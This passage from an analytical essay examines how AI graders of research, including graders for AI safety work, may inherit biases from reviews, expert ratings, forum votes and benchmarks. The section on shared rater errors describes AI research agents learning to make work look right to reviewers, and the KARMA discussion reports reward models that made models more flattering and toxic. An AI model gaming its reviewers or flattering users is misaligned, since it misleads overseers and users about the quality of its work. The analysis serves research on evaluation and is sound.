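The evidence is thin, however, as five per cent of 100 papers is only about five. Their real ICLR reviewers had scored them around 5 out of 10, and Li and colleagues mention only one that ICLR accepted, so the AI reviewer may not have undervalued them by much. Among the AI-written papers, those with more negative words tended to score higher, and their abstracts kept a positive tone throughout. The AI reviewer may therefore mark papers down more for a gloomy tone than for critical research. A critical school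 could still suffer if its members usually write in that tone.

*Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites an analysis in which AI reviews appeared to prefer AI papers, but differences in quality explained the preference. The analysis also found that fully AI-generated reviews gave papers similar ratings and distinguished poorly between good and bad ones. This alone would help low-effort work that looks competent, whoever wrote it, because careful work would gain little extra credit.

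*Generative artificial intelligence and the marginalization of minoritized knowledges in higher education* (2026), written from a disability studies perspective, argues that models equate length with quality and so disadvantage academic traditions that write concisely. This is plausible, but in the simulation by Li and colleagues, the AI papers were shorter than the human ones and scored higher. The bias toward length found in models that judge chatbot answers may not carry over to research papers.

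*Pre-review to Peer review* (2025) compares the scores that models and people gave papers with a measure of how conventional each paper is. Conventionality had a weak positive correlation with model scores (about 0.05 to 0.15) and a weak negative correlation with human scores (−0.13). Models and people both gave somewhat lower scores to disruptive papers, meaning those that later researchers treat as a break with earlier work.

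### Better reviews and the risk of orthodoxy

The evidence that AI reviews can be excellent is stronger than most of the evidence that they are biased. King and Worthington used 134 human reviews of 124 papers from a Harvard service that provides comments on drafts. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88 per cent rated their human review as high or very high in quality. Claude Opus 4.8 then reviewed the same papers, and GPT-5.5, a model from a different company, compared its reviews with the human ones. A review won only if GPT-5.5 chose it both when it was shown first and when it was shown second.

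Times Higher Education reports that GPT-5.5 compared pairs of AI and human reviews and preferred the AI review overall in every pair. Three former journal editors judged ten pairs each, without knowing which review was which, and preferred the AI review 87 per cent of the time. The AI reviews made incorrect claims about a third as often as the human reviews did.

Musgrave, in *The Machine Starts*, objects that the judges did not see the papers, so they may have rewarded a review's form instead of its substance. Dolan (2026), in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*, describes a later check that answers much of this objection. When GPT-5.5 also had the manuscript, it still preferred the AI review in at least 132 of the 134 pairs. Musgrave's objection to the rubric is harder to answer. He thinks a good human reviewer picks out the few most important points,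 and that a checklist of areas to cover gives little credit for this.

Other comparisons have been less one-sided. King and Worthington cite a study of 119 manuscripts at *BMJ Open* in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. *CMU Paper Reviewer*, a project page for an AI reviewing system, reports that when expert scientists judged each point in the reviews, GPT-5.2 matched or beat the best-rated human reviewer on 48.6 per cent of papers. Differences in the models, the human reviewers and the method of judging could all help explain why these results differ.

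King and Worthington warn that AI reviews could make science more uniform. They cite studies in which AI tended "toward the conventional, orthodox, and majoritarian ideas", according to Times Higher Education. Their experiment doesn't test this, and they say they did not measure the collective consequences of switching to AI reviewers. Every author could receive a better review while the field becomes narrower, if all the reviews push in the same direction. Because the papers in their experiment range from mathematical models to purely qualitative studies, the same data could show whether the AI's lead is equally large for each kind of work.

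Musgrave also describes a political version of the worry, in which review prompts entrench whatever views dominate a discipline when AI reviewing arrives. The sociology experiments make this plausible, since a few sentences in a prompt were enough to lower a school's scores. But a prompt is much easier to find and change than a standard that a grader has learned from thousands of labels, because a journal can publish its prompt, critics can object to it, and an editor can quickly rewrite it.

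### From prompted graders to trained ones

None of these experiments trained a grader on research labels, so they can't show what such training would do. A study of finance papers suggests that it could add the kind of judgment that schools disagree about most. In *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?*, Lu, Luo and Yu (2026) had GPT-4o referee papers from the 2024 finance conferences, then checked which ones the three leading finance journals published within two years. A paper that scored one standard deviation higher overall was 44 per cent more likely to appear in one of those journals.

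The model's scores for correctness and clarity predicted publication, but its scores for originality and significance did not, even when the model was first given a referees' guide that stresses importance. Lu and colleagues found the same split with GPT-5 and in a sample of 41 accounting papers. A prompted grader's scores may therefore not reflect the leading journals' view of which questions matter. But only about 18 of the 276 papers in the main sample reached those journals, so the study could easily have missed a weak relationship.

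Gong and colleagues' trained graders learned something about what leading journals publish, and they must have relied largely on a paper's question and theoretical framing, since the pitches contained little else. If a school of thought's standards lie mainly in its choice of questions, training on journal labels could teach a grader standards that a prompt alone does not supply. The comparison spans different fields and tasks, so it gives a reason to test this idea but does not prove it.

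Thelwall's reasoning about two models suggests such a test. A developer could have one model sort the 3,940 sociology articles into journal tiers under a neutral prompt, train it on journal tiers, and then have it sort the same articles again. Because the articles' quality would not have changed, any change in the gap between positivist and interpretivist articles would be a change in the model's bias, whatever the reference standard. Scores from expert panels would then be needed to show whether training had added or removed bias.

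## Graders of AI safety research trained on expert ratings and forum votes

Much AI safety research appears on blogs and forums, outside the ranked journals that supply labels in economics or psychology. A developer training a grader for it would probably use expert ratings or forum votes. Who rates and votes matters a great deal, because theorists and experimenters disagree about what counts as progress, and nobody can yet test many of their claims on the future systems they describe.

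### The TASTE benchmark

Baig and colleagues built TASTE to measure how well models judge proposals for AI safety research. They used its labels only to test models, but they suggest that developers use TASTE to check whether training methods improve models' research judgment.

They started with 93 proposals that researchers at Anthropic, the nonprofit Redwood Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had written for Anthropic's Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which questions might have prompted these proposals, then wrote new proposals to answer them. After several rounds of selection, 135 new proposals remained, three for each of 45 questions.

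The ten raters came from MATS, a research fellowship in AI safety, and Constellation, an independent research centre. They had between six months and four years of experience. Four of them scored each proposal from 1 to 5 and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Each rater had about ten minutes per proposal in total.

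Baig and colleagues measured how often a rater's preference between two proposals matched those of the two raters in the other pair. Guessing would produce a match 50 per cent of the time.

| Rater's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

Discussion did not raise agreement overall. Agreement rose from 53 to 68 per cent when discussion was combined with a filter that kept only strongly confident judgments, and the higher figure is based on about 60 comparisons. It rose further, to 83 per cent, when the rater's two scores were at least two points apart, but fewer than 20 comparisons met that condition.

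The benchmark therefore keeps only pairs in which one rater was strongly confident about both proposals after discussion and scored them at least two points apart. To get enough pairs, Baig and colleagues also compared proposals written for different questions. They then limited how often any proposal could appear, which reduced the total from 166 pairs to 92, covering 50 proposals. They estimate that other researchers agree with 77 per cent of the labels. In their summary, they report 83 per cent for the 50 pairs in which another rater had scored both proposals. Without the four most common proposals, the estimate falls to about 70 per cent.

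Baig and colleagues tested 19 models released between October 2025 and July 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came first with 60 per cent, followed by Moonshot's Kimi K3 with 59. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro came last with 41. Each score has a margin of error of roughly 10 points, so the ranking is very rough and most of the models did not clearly beat guessing. The people in the comparison also had an advantage, because they had discussed the proposals with a colleague, while each model worked alone.

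The main test asked models to predict a particular rater's preference. Claude Opus 5's score rose from 51 to 62 per cent when it was asked for its own judgment instead. Kimi K3 reached 66 per cent when it received examples of past ratings as well as the raters' instructions. Even these models can therefore score above 60 per cent, and newer ones may do better.

The instructions told raters to ignore how well a proposal answered its question, but models often relied on this anyway when both proposals answered the same question. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five models by an average of 17 points, in a test of only 18 pairs.

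Another weakness looks more like a difference in values. Baig and colleagues asked the same five models which proposal in each pair was more important and which was more novel. The models' judgments of importance correlated with their own preferences at 0.56 to 0.83, but with the raters' preferences at only 0.07 to 0.23. Their judgments of novelty correlated better with the raters' preferences, at 0.36 to 0.51, but had little connection with the models' own. The models could apparently recognise a quality associated with the raters' choices, but they gave it little weight in their own.

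### Experimenters judging experiments

TASTE drew on the empirical school of safety research at every stage. The original proposals were all for empirical research. Baig and colleagues then used similarity to the fellowship's existing proposals as a measure of quality when choosing among new proposals, which they think made the proposals better but less novel. The raters were empirical researchers, and their instructions asked them to grade as a mentor in the fellowship would. The top score was for ideas that would make a good post on Anthropic's alignment blog. A plan to prove a theorem about agents had almost no chance of entering the dataset, so TASTE cannot show how the raters or the models would have judged one.

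Before discussion, ten raters from one school agreed barely more often than chance would predict. They may still have shared standards, because a standard that all the raters hold, such as the demand for a measurable result, cannot separate two proposals that both meet it. The raters could disagree only about the remaining differences. A school's most basic standards may therefore show up in its preferences only if the dataset includes work from outside the school.

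Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had Fable 5 sort 129 disagreements by their main cause.

| Main cause of the disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different empirical expectations, such as how well a technique will generalise | 23% |
| Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One rater misread the proposal | 17% |
| One rater did not know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
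| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far a proposal had to answer the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

The first two causes resemble the dispute between theorists and experimenters, who differ on whether success with today's models will carry over to more capable ones. Here the raters belonged to a single school, so their disagreements are not evidence of a split between paradigms. But these are harder to settle than disagreements caused by a misreading. In one discussion, one rater defended a proposal as a simple first step and the other thought it lacked novelty. They understood each other's reasons and kept their rankings.

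Keeping only confident and clear-cut judgments does not directly remove such disputes from the benchmark, because the filters require one rater to be confident but do not require anyone else to agree. For 16 of the 92 pairs, most of the other pair's comparisons went against the label. If the panel had included theorists, a clash between a confident theorist and a confident experimenter would have passed both filters, and the label would have depended on which of them supplied it. However, Baig and colleagues chose the filters because they raised agreement, and a developer who did the same with a mixed panel would tend to choose filters that remove these clashes. The labels would then be more reliable, but a grader could score well on them without having learned anything about the questions that divide the field.

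Two of the ten raters also supplied 65 of the 92 labels (38 and 27), and four supplied none. A grader could therefore do well by learning what one or two people like. When given examples of past ratings, some models often based their predictions on the techniques that a particular rater seemed to favour. One model wrote that the rater who supplied 38 labels tended to mark down ideas that relied heavily on synthetic data. Baig and colleagues consider such rules of thumb a poor substitute for research judgment. Adding examples to the instructions raised Kimi K3's accuracy by 7 points but lowered Opus 5's by 10.

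Baig and colleagues acknowledge that their ten raters may not represent the field, and they recommend that future projects assign raters to their narrower areas of expertise. This would bring the labels closer to the judgment of a panel from the work's own school, but it would not help compare an experiment with a theorem unless some raters also judged both. A small first step would be to have theorists score TASTE's 50 proposals, which would show whether the two schools rank experiments differently.

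### Rating arguments instead of conclusions

Much of the theorists' work consists of arguments, which need a different kind of label. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld et al., 2025) contains 951 critiques of texts on AI safety, decision theory, ethics and other subjects. Many of the questions in these texts have no answer to look up and no agreed method for finding one. The researchers assume that people can still judge an argument more objectively than its conclusion. If so, members of rival schools might agree that an objection is strong while disagreeing about who is right.

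The raters scored each critique between 0 and 1 on several qualities, including how central its target was to the original text and how successfully it attacked that target. To see how far they could agree, four raters scored the same 52 critiques, and two others scored some of those critiques. They then spent seven or eight hours in meetings discussing their ratings. They were instructed to change a rating only for reasons to do with the argument, not merely because others disagreed.

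Before the discussion, each rater differed from the group's final average by 0.08 to 0.13. Afterwards, the difference was 0.06 to 0.07. The raters agreed closely on the strength of one critique although they held opposite views about its conclusion. Only three large disagreements remained: what a text meant, whether an example was intuitively convincing, and how far the original text had already allowed for the objection.

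This is encouraging, but the raters were a small group. Cooper supplied 946 of the 1,458 ratings, covering almost every critique, and four of the six raters co-wrote the paper. Cooper and colleagues found that differences in interpretation caused far more trouble than differences over conclusions, but they say other raters might have produced a different result. Theorists and experimenters who have argued for years may also be less willing to change their ratings than colleagues on a joint project.

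When raters change their minds after a discussion, the dataset keeps the original rating and adds a comment explaining the change. Developers can therefore see where people disagreed and why, which would be valuable in any divided field. TASTE's filtered labels don't include this information, but Baig and colleagues offer safety researchers the full set of ratings on request.

### Training on an expert's feedback

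In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5 on feedback about alignment research. The model received research proposals from MATS and the Anthropic Fellows Program, and for each one it wrote a plan for the best first experiment. An expert wrote a detailed report on the plan and scored it from 0 to 100, where 50 meant the level of a typical alignment researcher.

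The expert was another AI model, Claude Opus 4.5, standing in for a person. Training Haiku directly on the expert's scores raised those scores by 18 points but required a very large number of expert reports. To get the same improvement with less of the expert's time, Ye and Benton trained a second copy of Haiku to imitate the expert's grading and used it as the reward model, updating it with new expert reports during training. Training with this grader produced the full 18-point improvement with a tenth as many expert reports.

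When Haiku graded plans with only a prompt, training on its scores produced 39 per cent of the improvement before the expert's scores began to fall while Haiku's kept rising. Written reasons seem to help prevent this. In a parallel experiment on short stories, a grader that had learned only from the expert's scores broke down within about 200 training steps, much sooner than one that had learned from the expert's full reports. If that also holds for research, graders would learn an expert's standards more faithfully from written reviews than from scores or votes alone.

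The experiment shows that a grader can learn an expert's taste, but not that the taste is good, since no person checked the plans. The instructions also excluded theoretical work by asking for an experiment that one researcher could finish in about a week. A theorist's first step, such as stating the problem more precisely, would not have qualified.

Reducing the number of reports needed to train a grader could help or hurt a small school of thought. A school with few members might then be able to train one. But the least demanding version that produced the full improvement still began with 3,000 graded plans. Grading them would take a human expert 500 hours, even at ten minutes each. Few researchers would agree to this, so the grades would probably come from a handful of people or from another AI model.

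### Votes on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum

Forum votes are far more plentiful than expert ratings. LessWrong is a forum on rationality and AI that Yudkowsky founded in 2009. The Alignment Forum is a companion site for alignment research, and its posts also appear on LessWrong. *Preparing for AI-assisted alignment research* suggests that comments on such posts could help teach an AI to judge and improve its own ideas, and notes that a dataset of alignment writing already exists.

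LessWrong gives more weight to votes from members with more karma, which they earn when others vote for their posts and comments. Members can also cast a strong vote, which adds several times as many points as an ordinary one if the voter has a lot of karma. The Alignment Forum keeps its own score, which counts only the votes of its approved members and weights them by the karma they have earned there.

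Weighting votes by karma is a sensible way to limit the influence of newcomers and careless voters, but it can also increase a majority's advantage. Suppose 80 readers belong to school A and 20 to school B, and everyone casts a strong vote for each post from their own school and ignores the rest. If every vote were worth one point, each A post would get 80 points and each B post would get 20. But if A's members have earned more karma, so that their strong votes are worth 6 points and those of B's members are worth 3, each A post gets 480 points and each B post gets 60. The ratio rises from 4:1 to 8:1. A's authors then earn karma faster, which gives their future votes even more weight.

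Unlike average citations, vote totals grow with the size of a school of thought, because a reader can vote for any number of posts. A developer could reduce this effect by comparing only posts with similar audiences, but forums do not record which school a voter belongs to.

A grader trained on these votes might favour a different school from one trained on TASTE. LessWrong has long hosted work in MIRI's tradition, while TASTE's raters were all experimenters. If both graders scored the same theoretical and experimental posts but differed in how much higher they scored one kind than the other, at least one grader would have to be biased.

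Nobody seems to have published a grader of research trained on votes from either forum. The closest case is KARMA, in which Scott and Roberts trained a small model on about 400,000 comments from 14,000 Reddit communities. They labelled a comment as rewarding if its score was at least 40 per cent of its parent comment's score. The model predicted 71 per cent of these labels correctly, and Scott and Roberts then used it as a reward model for six other language models.

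After training on ordinary chat data with this reward, all six models did worse on a test of whether they repeat common misconceptions, though their general knowledge hardly changed. Scott and Roberts conclude that Reddit's votes themselves reward something that conflicts with accuracy. The evidence for this is weaker because three of the six models improved on the same test when they trained on Reddit conversations directly. Scott and Roberts also did not try a different reward, so any training of this kind might have had the same effect. Readers of a research forum probably care more about accuracy than most Reddit users do, but they too may vote for a post because it is enjoyable or supports their side.

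KARMA also shows that a better predictor of votes can be a worse guide to quality. Adding each comment's community and time of posting to the reward model's input improved its predictions by 3 to 4 per cent. But one of the two models trained with this version became more toxic and more likely to flatter users than it had been before any such training, and the other had mixed results. Scott and Roberts think the reward model had learned shortcuts about what each community likes. A research grader that recognised a post's school of thought could similarly predict its votes more accurately without judging the research any better.

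### Errors that raters share

Expert ratings avoid some of the problems with votes, but experts can all make the same error. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that such shared errors could lead people to deploy a dangerous AI system by mistake, even if none of the AI agents doing the safety research is trying to sabotage it.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment is difficult to measure because nobody can safely put a powerful AI in a position to do serious harm and watch what it does. Researchers have to rely on indirect evidence, such as tests of honesty, and judge how much it shows. Bowkis and colleagues believe human judgment is systematically flawed on some of these questions, and an AI trained on people's approval will learn those flaws. Training also rewards research for looking right, so the errors that survive will tend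 to be those reviewers are least likely to notice.

Errors that people or models share are especially dangerous when someone combines several results. Suppose each of five experiments has a 10 per cent chance of missing deception in a model. If the experiments fail independently, all five will miss it in only one in 100,000 cases. If they rest on the same assumption and fail together whenever it is false, all five will miss it in one in 10 cases. Researchers who share methods and biases create this problem, and AI agents with the same parameters and training data could make it worse.

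Agreement among the raters who label a grader's training data does not show that they are right. In the nineteenth century, most physicists believed that light travels through a substance called the ether, and a panel of them would have labelled research on it very consistently. TASTE's 77 per cent agreement could likewise include mistakes that experimenters share. Adding theorists to the panel would help expose these mistakes, except those that theorists also make.

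Physicists eventually corrected their mistake through further experiments. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that alignment researchers can rely on this, because the first clear sign of an error might be a catastrophe. They see two possible ways forward, both of which remain open research problems. Developers could train AI on tasks that people can check and try to predict how well it will do on tasks they can't check, or they could break hard judgments into parts that are easier to check.

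### The case for using expert labels anyway

Clymer (2025), in *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do*, argues that graders can start with wrong opinions as long as they recognise good ways of improving an opinion, such as changing it in response to evidence and identifying what is still uncertain. Developers could train AI on questions the graders have no strong views about and hope that it keeps the same habits on harder ones. Clymer accepts that some bias would remain, but thinks the right test is whether the AI reaches better conclusions than people would without it.

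Clymer suggests checking this by training an AI without data from after 2020 and seeing whether it discovers the main results of the following years. This would be a tougher test than agreement with raters. But someone would have to decide which results were the main ones, and theorists and experimenters would probably disagree.

The discussion under Clymer's post soon became a dispute between schools of thought. One critic argued that solving alignment requires a deep understanding of intelligence and agency, and that ordinary machine-learning experiments are only a small part of the work. Another reader replied that such experiments can improve the chances of success without any deep understanding. The answer partly determines whether experimenters' labels are good enough, so those labels cannot be used to settle the dispute.

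A narrower defence applies only to experimental work. Carlsmith (2025) argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that people can trust experts to evaluate empirical alignment research because it resembles normal science. Kuhn used this term for research within an accepted paradigm, where scientists largely agree on what a good result looks like. The argument supports using experimenters' labels to compare experiments, but not to judge theoretical work.

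Even the narrower defence has a weakness. A reply to the essay on LessWrong points out that experiments also depend on conceptual judgment, and that some alignment experiments probably do not measure what their authors think they do. Finding out which ones would take conceptual work. A grader trained only on experimenters' preferences might therefore score an experiment highly despite a flaw that a theorist would have noticed.

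## Can shared criteria or experimental outcomes give a neutral standard?

Developers could avoid relying on any school's preferences by finding a standard that every school accepts. They could give the grader a list of shared criteria, or train it on experimental results instead of people's opinions.

### Kuhn's five criteria

The best-known list of shared criteria comes from Kuhn himself. In *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice* (1977), he named five characteristics of a good scientific theory:

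- Accuracy means that the theory agrees with existing experiments and observations.
- Consistency means that it contradicts neither itself nor accepted theories of related subjects.
- Scope means that it explains more than its inventors designed it to explain.
- Simplicity means that it brings order to facts that would otherwise seem unconnected.
- Fruitfulness means that it leads to new findings.

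Kuhn thought that scientists could share all five criteria and still disagree, partly because each criterion is imprecise. Simplicity, for example, can mean using fewer circles or needing less calculation. Copernicus's sun-centred system needed only one circle per planet to explain roughly why planets sometimes seem to move backwards, while Ptolemy's earth-centred system needed two. But calculating a planet's exact position, which was what astronomers did, took about as much work in either system.

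The criteria can also conflict. The physics of the day relied on a stationary earth to explain why stones fall, so consistency with that physics favoured Ptolemy. Accuracy couldn't settle the choice, because Copernicus's system was no more accurate than Ptolemy's until Kepler revised it, more than sixty years after Copernicus died.

Even when the schools agree on every mark, a grading rubric may not be neutral, because someone has to choose the weights and that choice can decide the ranking. Suppose theorists and experimenters both give a theoretical paper 9 for scope and 3 for agreement with experiment, and an experimental paper 4 and 8. With equal weights, both papers average 6. If scope counts for 60 per cent, the theoretical paper scores higher, by 6.6 to 5.6. If it counts for 40 per cent, the experimental paper scores higher, by 6.4 to 5.4.

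Using rankings instead of marks doesn't help. As *Objectivity, ambiguity and theory choice* explains, the philosopher Samir Okasha applied the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting and concluded that no rule meeting certain desirable conditions can combine separate rankings for each criterion into one overall ranking.

### Longino's alternative list

Schools can also disagree about what belongs on the list. Helen Longino (1996), in *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science*, collected a different set of criteria from feminist writing about science. It keeps agreement with the data and adds five others:

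- Novelty favours theories that depart from accepted ones or explain neglected phenomena.
- Ontological heterogeneity favours theories that treat different kinds of things as equally basic, and not as variants of one standard kind.
- Mutuality of interaction favours theories in which causes run in several directions.
- Applicability to human needs favours research that could reduce hunger or illness, for example.
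- Diffusion of power favours research that people can use or join without rare expertise or expensive equipment.

Two of Longino's criteria, novelty and heterogeneity, almost reverse items on Kuhn's list. A theory that breaks with accepted theories does better on novelty but worse on Kuhn's criterion of consistency. Heterogeneity conflicts with simplicity in a similar way. Longino's example is the standard economic model of a household, in which the head makes the decisions and everyone shares the same interests. A model in which family members have separate interests is less simple, but it can reveal inequality inside the home. If both models fit the data equally well, Longino argues, simplicity is a reason to prefer the first only if simpler theories are more likely to be true.

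Longino doesn't claim that every scientist should adopt the second list, and its last two criteria concern the effects of research more than its truth. But her argument poses a problem for anyone writing a neutral rubric, because the seemingly harmless criterion of fit with established theory puts any school that rejects that theory at a disadvantage.

### Laudan's defence of shared standards

The philosopher Larry Laudan thought that Kuhn had made shared standards look weaker than they are by choosing vague ones. In *Demystifying Underdetermination* (1990), he offered more precise ones, such as preferring theories that contain no contradictions, that correctly predict something surprising, and that have passed many kinds of test. He accepted that standards sometimes leave the choice between theories open, but denied that they always do.

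Laudan's main example is a dispute about the shape of the earth. Newton's theory implied that the spinning earth bulges at the equator. The followers of Descartes expected a perfect sphere or a shape stretched towards the poles. Both sides accepted the same surveying methods, so the Academy of Sciences in Paris sent expeditions to Peru and Lapland to take measurements. The scientists who assembled the evidence mostly sympathised with Descartes's side, but they agreed with everyone else that the earth bulges at the equator. Laudan concluded that when two theories make conflicting predictions, and a test presupposes neither theory, scientists should accept the theory that predicted correctly.

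The example shows that two schools can settle a dispute by a rule they share. Such a rule is less helpful for grading research, because a grader often has to judge a proposal before anyone has run the test. It also can't settle which questions matter. The Academy could use it to decide who was right about the earth's shape, but not whether the answer was worth an expedition to Peru. In AI alignment, theorists and experimenters often disagree about systems that nobody has built, so they may have no test to run yet.

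Laudan had earlier proposed that scientists should accept the research tradition that has solved the most problems, a standard that came closer to measuring importance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historicist Theories of Scientific Rationality* raises the objection that schools may count problems differently. For example, explaining the motion of the planets could count as one solved problem or eight.

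### Two readings of "rigour"

People who write rubrics often avoid these disputes by using words that every school accepts, such as "rigour" in the REF's 2021 guidance. Thelwall and colleagues think the guidance is probably fairly neutral, partly because nobody seems to have seriously challenged its wording. But the wording is vague. They point out that "rigour" can mean reproducibility, or it can include reflexivity (researchers' examination of their own influence on the study), a coherent interpretation and richness of context.

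The two readings can lead to opposite advice. A sociologist might interview thirty care workers over two years and change the questions as the work goes on. A fixed questionnaire would make the study more rigorous on the first reading, because another researcher could repeat it, but it could make the study less rigorous on the second, because the sociologist could no longer follow up an unexpected answer.

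Members of a human panel can argue about which interpretation of a criterion such as rigour suits a study, but an AI grader has to choose one alone, and the rubric doesn't show which one the grader used. If the developer defines rigour as reproducibility, many interpretive sociologists will reject the rubric. If the developer includes both that definition and the sociologists' own, and tells the grader to use whichever suits the study, the grader must first classify the study, and work from different schools is no longer judged by the same standard.

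A vague rubric may still work tolerably well. In the sociology experiments, the neutral prompt, which used the REF's guidance, led to similar scores for most pairs of rival paradigms, though no experts checked the scores.

### Training on experimental results

Developers can remove reviewers' opinions from the labels by training a model to predict experimental results. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) did this in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, using pairs of ideas from papers at leading AI conferences. Each example gave a research goal, such as getting a language model to break its safety rules, and described two methods with their results removed. The label recorded which method had performed better on more benchmarks, and every pair had results on at least three.

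Wen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs of ideas and combined it with a system that searched earlier papers for relevant evidence. They tested it on pairs in which at least one idea appeared after June 2024, when GPT-4.1's training data ended. As in the tests of Scientific Judge, the model had to choose correctly whichever idea was shown first. Guessing afresh for each order would score 25 per cent, while guessing once and keeping the same choice would score 50.

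| Test | Pairs | Trained system | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published ideas, all fields | 1,585 | 77.0% | 51.9% (GPT-4.1 without this training) |
| Published ideas in language processing | 45 | 64.4% | 48.9% (majority vote of five experts) |
| Unpublished ideas | 33 | 63.6% | – |

The two smaller tests are much weaker evidence than the first. In one, the system got 29 pairs right and the experts got 22, but picking the best expert on each topic after the fact raised the human score to 27. In the other, which used unpublished ideas, the system was right 21 times out of 33, and random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve.

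The system did resist some prejudices that affect reviewers. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas barely changed its accuracy. It was also less easily misled than the experts by mathematically complicated ideas that turned out not to work.

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) uses a larger dataset of 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards, most of which rank methods by a single measure. The paper's small trained model was right on 77.1 per cent of the test pairs, compared with 61.1 per cent for GPT-5. On leaderboards outside language processing, such as those for speech synthesis, its best version was right on only 49.1 per cent and GPT-5 on 46.0, so the lead shrank from 16 points to about 3. The same model had scored at most 12.6 per cent on these pairs before training,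 so much of the benefit of training carried over to new fields. One version also gave "more recent" as a reason for some of its choices, although the descriptions contained no dates.

Newer models can make useful predictions without such training. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked five models to predict how 269 proposed changes would affect scores on eight machine-learning tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall for 82 per cent of the changes. Its predictions accounted for about half the variation in the results, though like the other models it underestimated large effects.

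Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, added records of earlier experiments to a model's prompt and tested it on new experiments in the same five research settings. The records raised the average correlation between the predicted and actual rankings from 0.51 to 0.77. A developer could therefore build a fairly good grader of experiments without reviews, citations or votes.

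### Work that benchmarks cannot judge

All these studies need a numerical result, and some schools rarely produce one. Wen and colleagues filtered out non-empirical papers, including those about "rethinking" or "understanding" a topic. *Logical Induction* has no benchmark score, so a dataset like theirs would leave it out. That does no harm if people use a grader trained on such a dataset only to choose between experiments. But if a funder used it to rank every proposal, theorists would have to submit work that a benchmark can measure or accept scores from a grader that was never trained to judge their kind of work.

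Wen and colleagues also compared ideas only within the same paper. This was sensible, because two papers may test their methods under different conditions. But methods from rival schools seldom appear in the same table of results, so the labels contain little information about how one school's work compares with another's.

Experimental outcomes still depend on what people choose to measure. Wen and colleagues treated a method that won on four of five benchmarks as the better one, regardless of which benchmark it lost. If the four it won measured how often a model refuses harmful requests and the fifth measured whether it deceives its users, a researcher worried about deception might reasonably prefer the other method. Reviewers also have some influence, because the pairs of methods came from papers that conferences had accepted. If reviewers reject experiments from one school of thought,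 those results never enter the dataset.

Some outcomes are indirect measures of a community's opinions. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, score a model's research ideas by whether later papers pursue them. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) describes the scientific community's later behaviour as an outcome independent of any rater. No single rater determines that behaviour, but it still depends on the sizes of the schools. If school A publishes 800 papers a year and school B publishes 200, an idea that interests only A has four times as many chances to appear in a later paper as one that interests only B.

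### Neural networks before 2012

The history of neural networks shows how a grader trained on reviews could have gone wrong. A neural network learns from examples how to represent images or text. By 2000 many machine-learning researchers preferred methods with a clearer mathematical theory, such as support vector machines. According to a 2003 paper on reading handwriting by Patrice Simard, Dave Steinkraus and John Platt, the organisers of NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, pointed out in 2000 that submissions with "neural networks" in the title were less likely to be accepted and that those mentioning support vector machines were more likely to be.

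A similar dispute arose in computer vision, where researchers usually designed by hand the features a program should look for, such as edges. In 2012 Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, complained to the organisers of CVPR, a leading vision conference, about the reviews of a paper he had co-written. The paper's network labelled the objects in a scene, and he said it beat all published results on three standard datasets. The network also learned all its features from data, and LeCun said the reviewers had counted this against the paper. This is his side of the story, but if it's accurate, the reviewers marked the paper down for breaking with their school's usual method.

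Later that year a neural network won the ImageNet contest for recognising objects in photographs. The correct label was missing from its five best guesses for 15.3 per cent of the images, compared with 26.2 per cent for the next best team. Neural networks soon became the dominant method in the field.

A grader trained on the NIPS decisions of 2000 would probably have learned to give papers on neural networks low scores. This would have raised its pairwise accuracy by helping it match the conference's decisions. The reviewers may have had good reasons to reject these papers at the time, since many may have been weak and neural networks often lost to simpler methods. But the grader could have kept applying the same standard after those reasons no longer held.

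A grader trained on experimental results would probably have done better on LeCun's paper, but it might not have foreseen the ImageNet result. Before 2012, neural networks had excellent results on handwritten digits, but the winners of the 2010 and 2011 ImageNet contests used hand-designed features and support vector machines. Large collections of labelled images and faster chips then changed which method worked best. Past results depend on the data and computers of their time, so a grader trained on them can also favour an established school.

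Kuhn's criteria wouldn't have settled the matter either. Simplicity, for example, could favour a support vector machine, which was easier to analyse, or a neural network, which needed no hand-designed features.

### Back-testing a grader

Developers could check these guesses with a back-test, which gives a model only the information available at some past date and compares its judgments with what happened next. For neural networks, a developer would train a language model on text written before 2012, then train one copy on reviews from that period and another on experimental results from the same period. Both copies would score papers in which neural-network researchers and their rivals worked on the same tasks, and the developer would compare the scores with how well the methods worked later. If the copy trained on reviews undervalued neural networks much more than the other did, the reviews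 would be the likely cause.

Today's models are unsuitable because their training data reveals which side won. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) includes a prompt that tells a model to use only information that was public before a given date, but an instruction can't remove later knowledge from the model's parameters. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, which sets out a protocol and a pilot in astronomy, strictly controls which documents a model can look up but still treats what the model learned in training as an unsolved threat.

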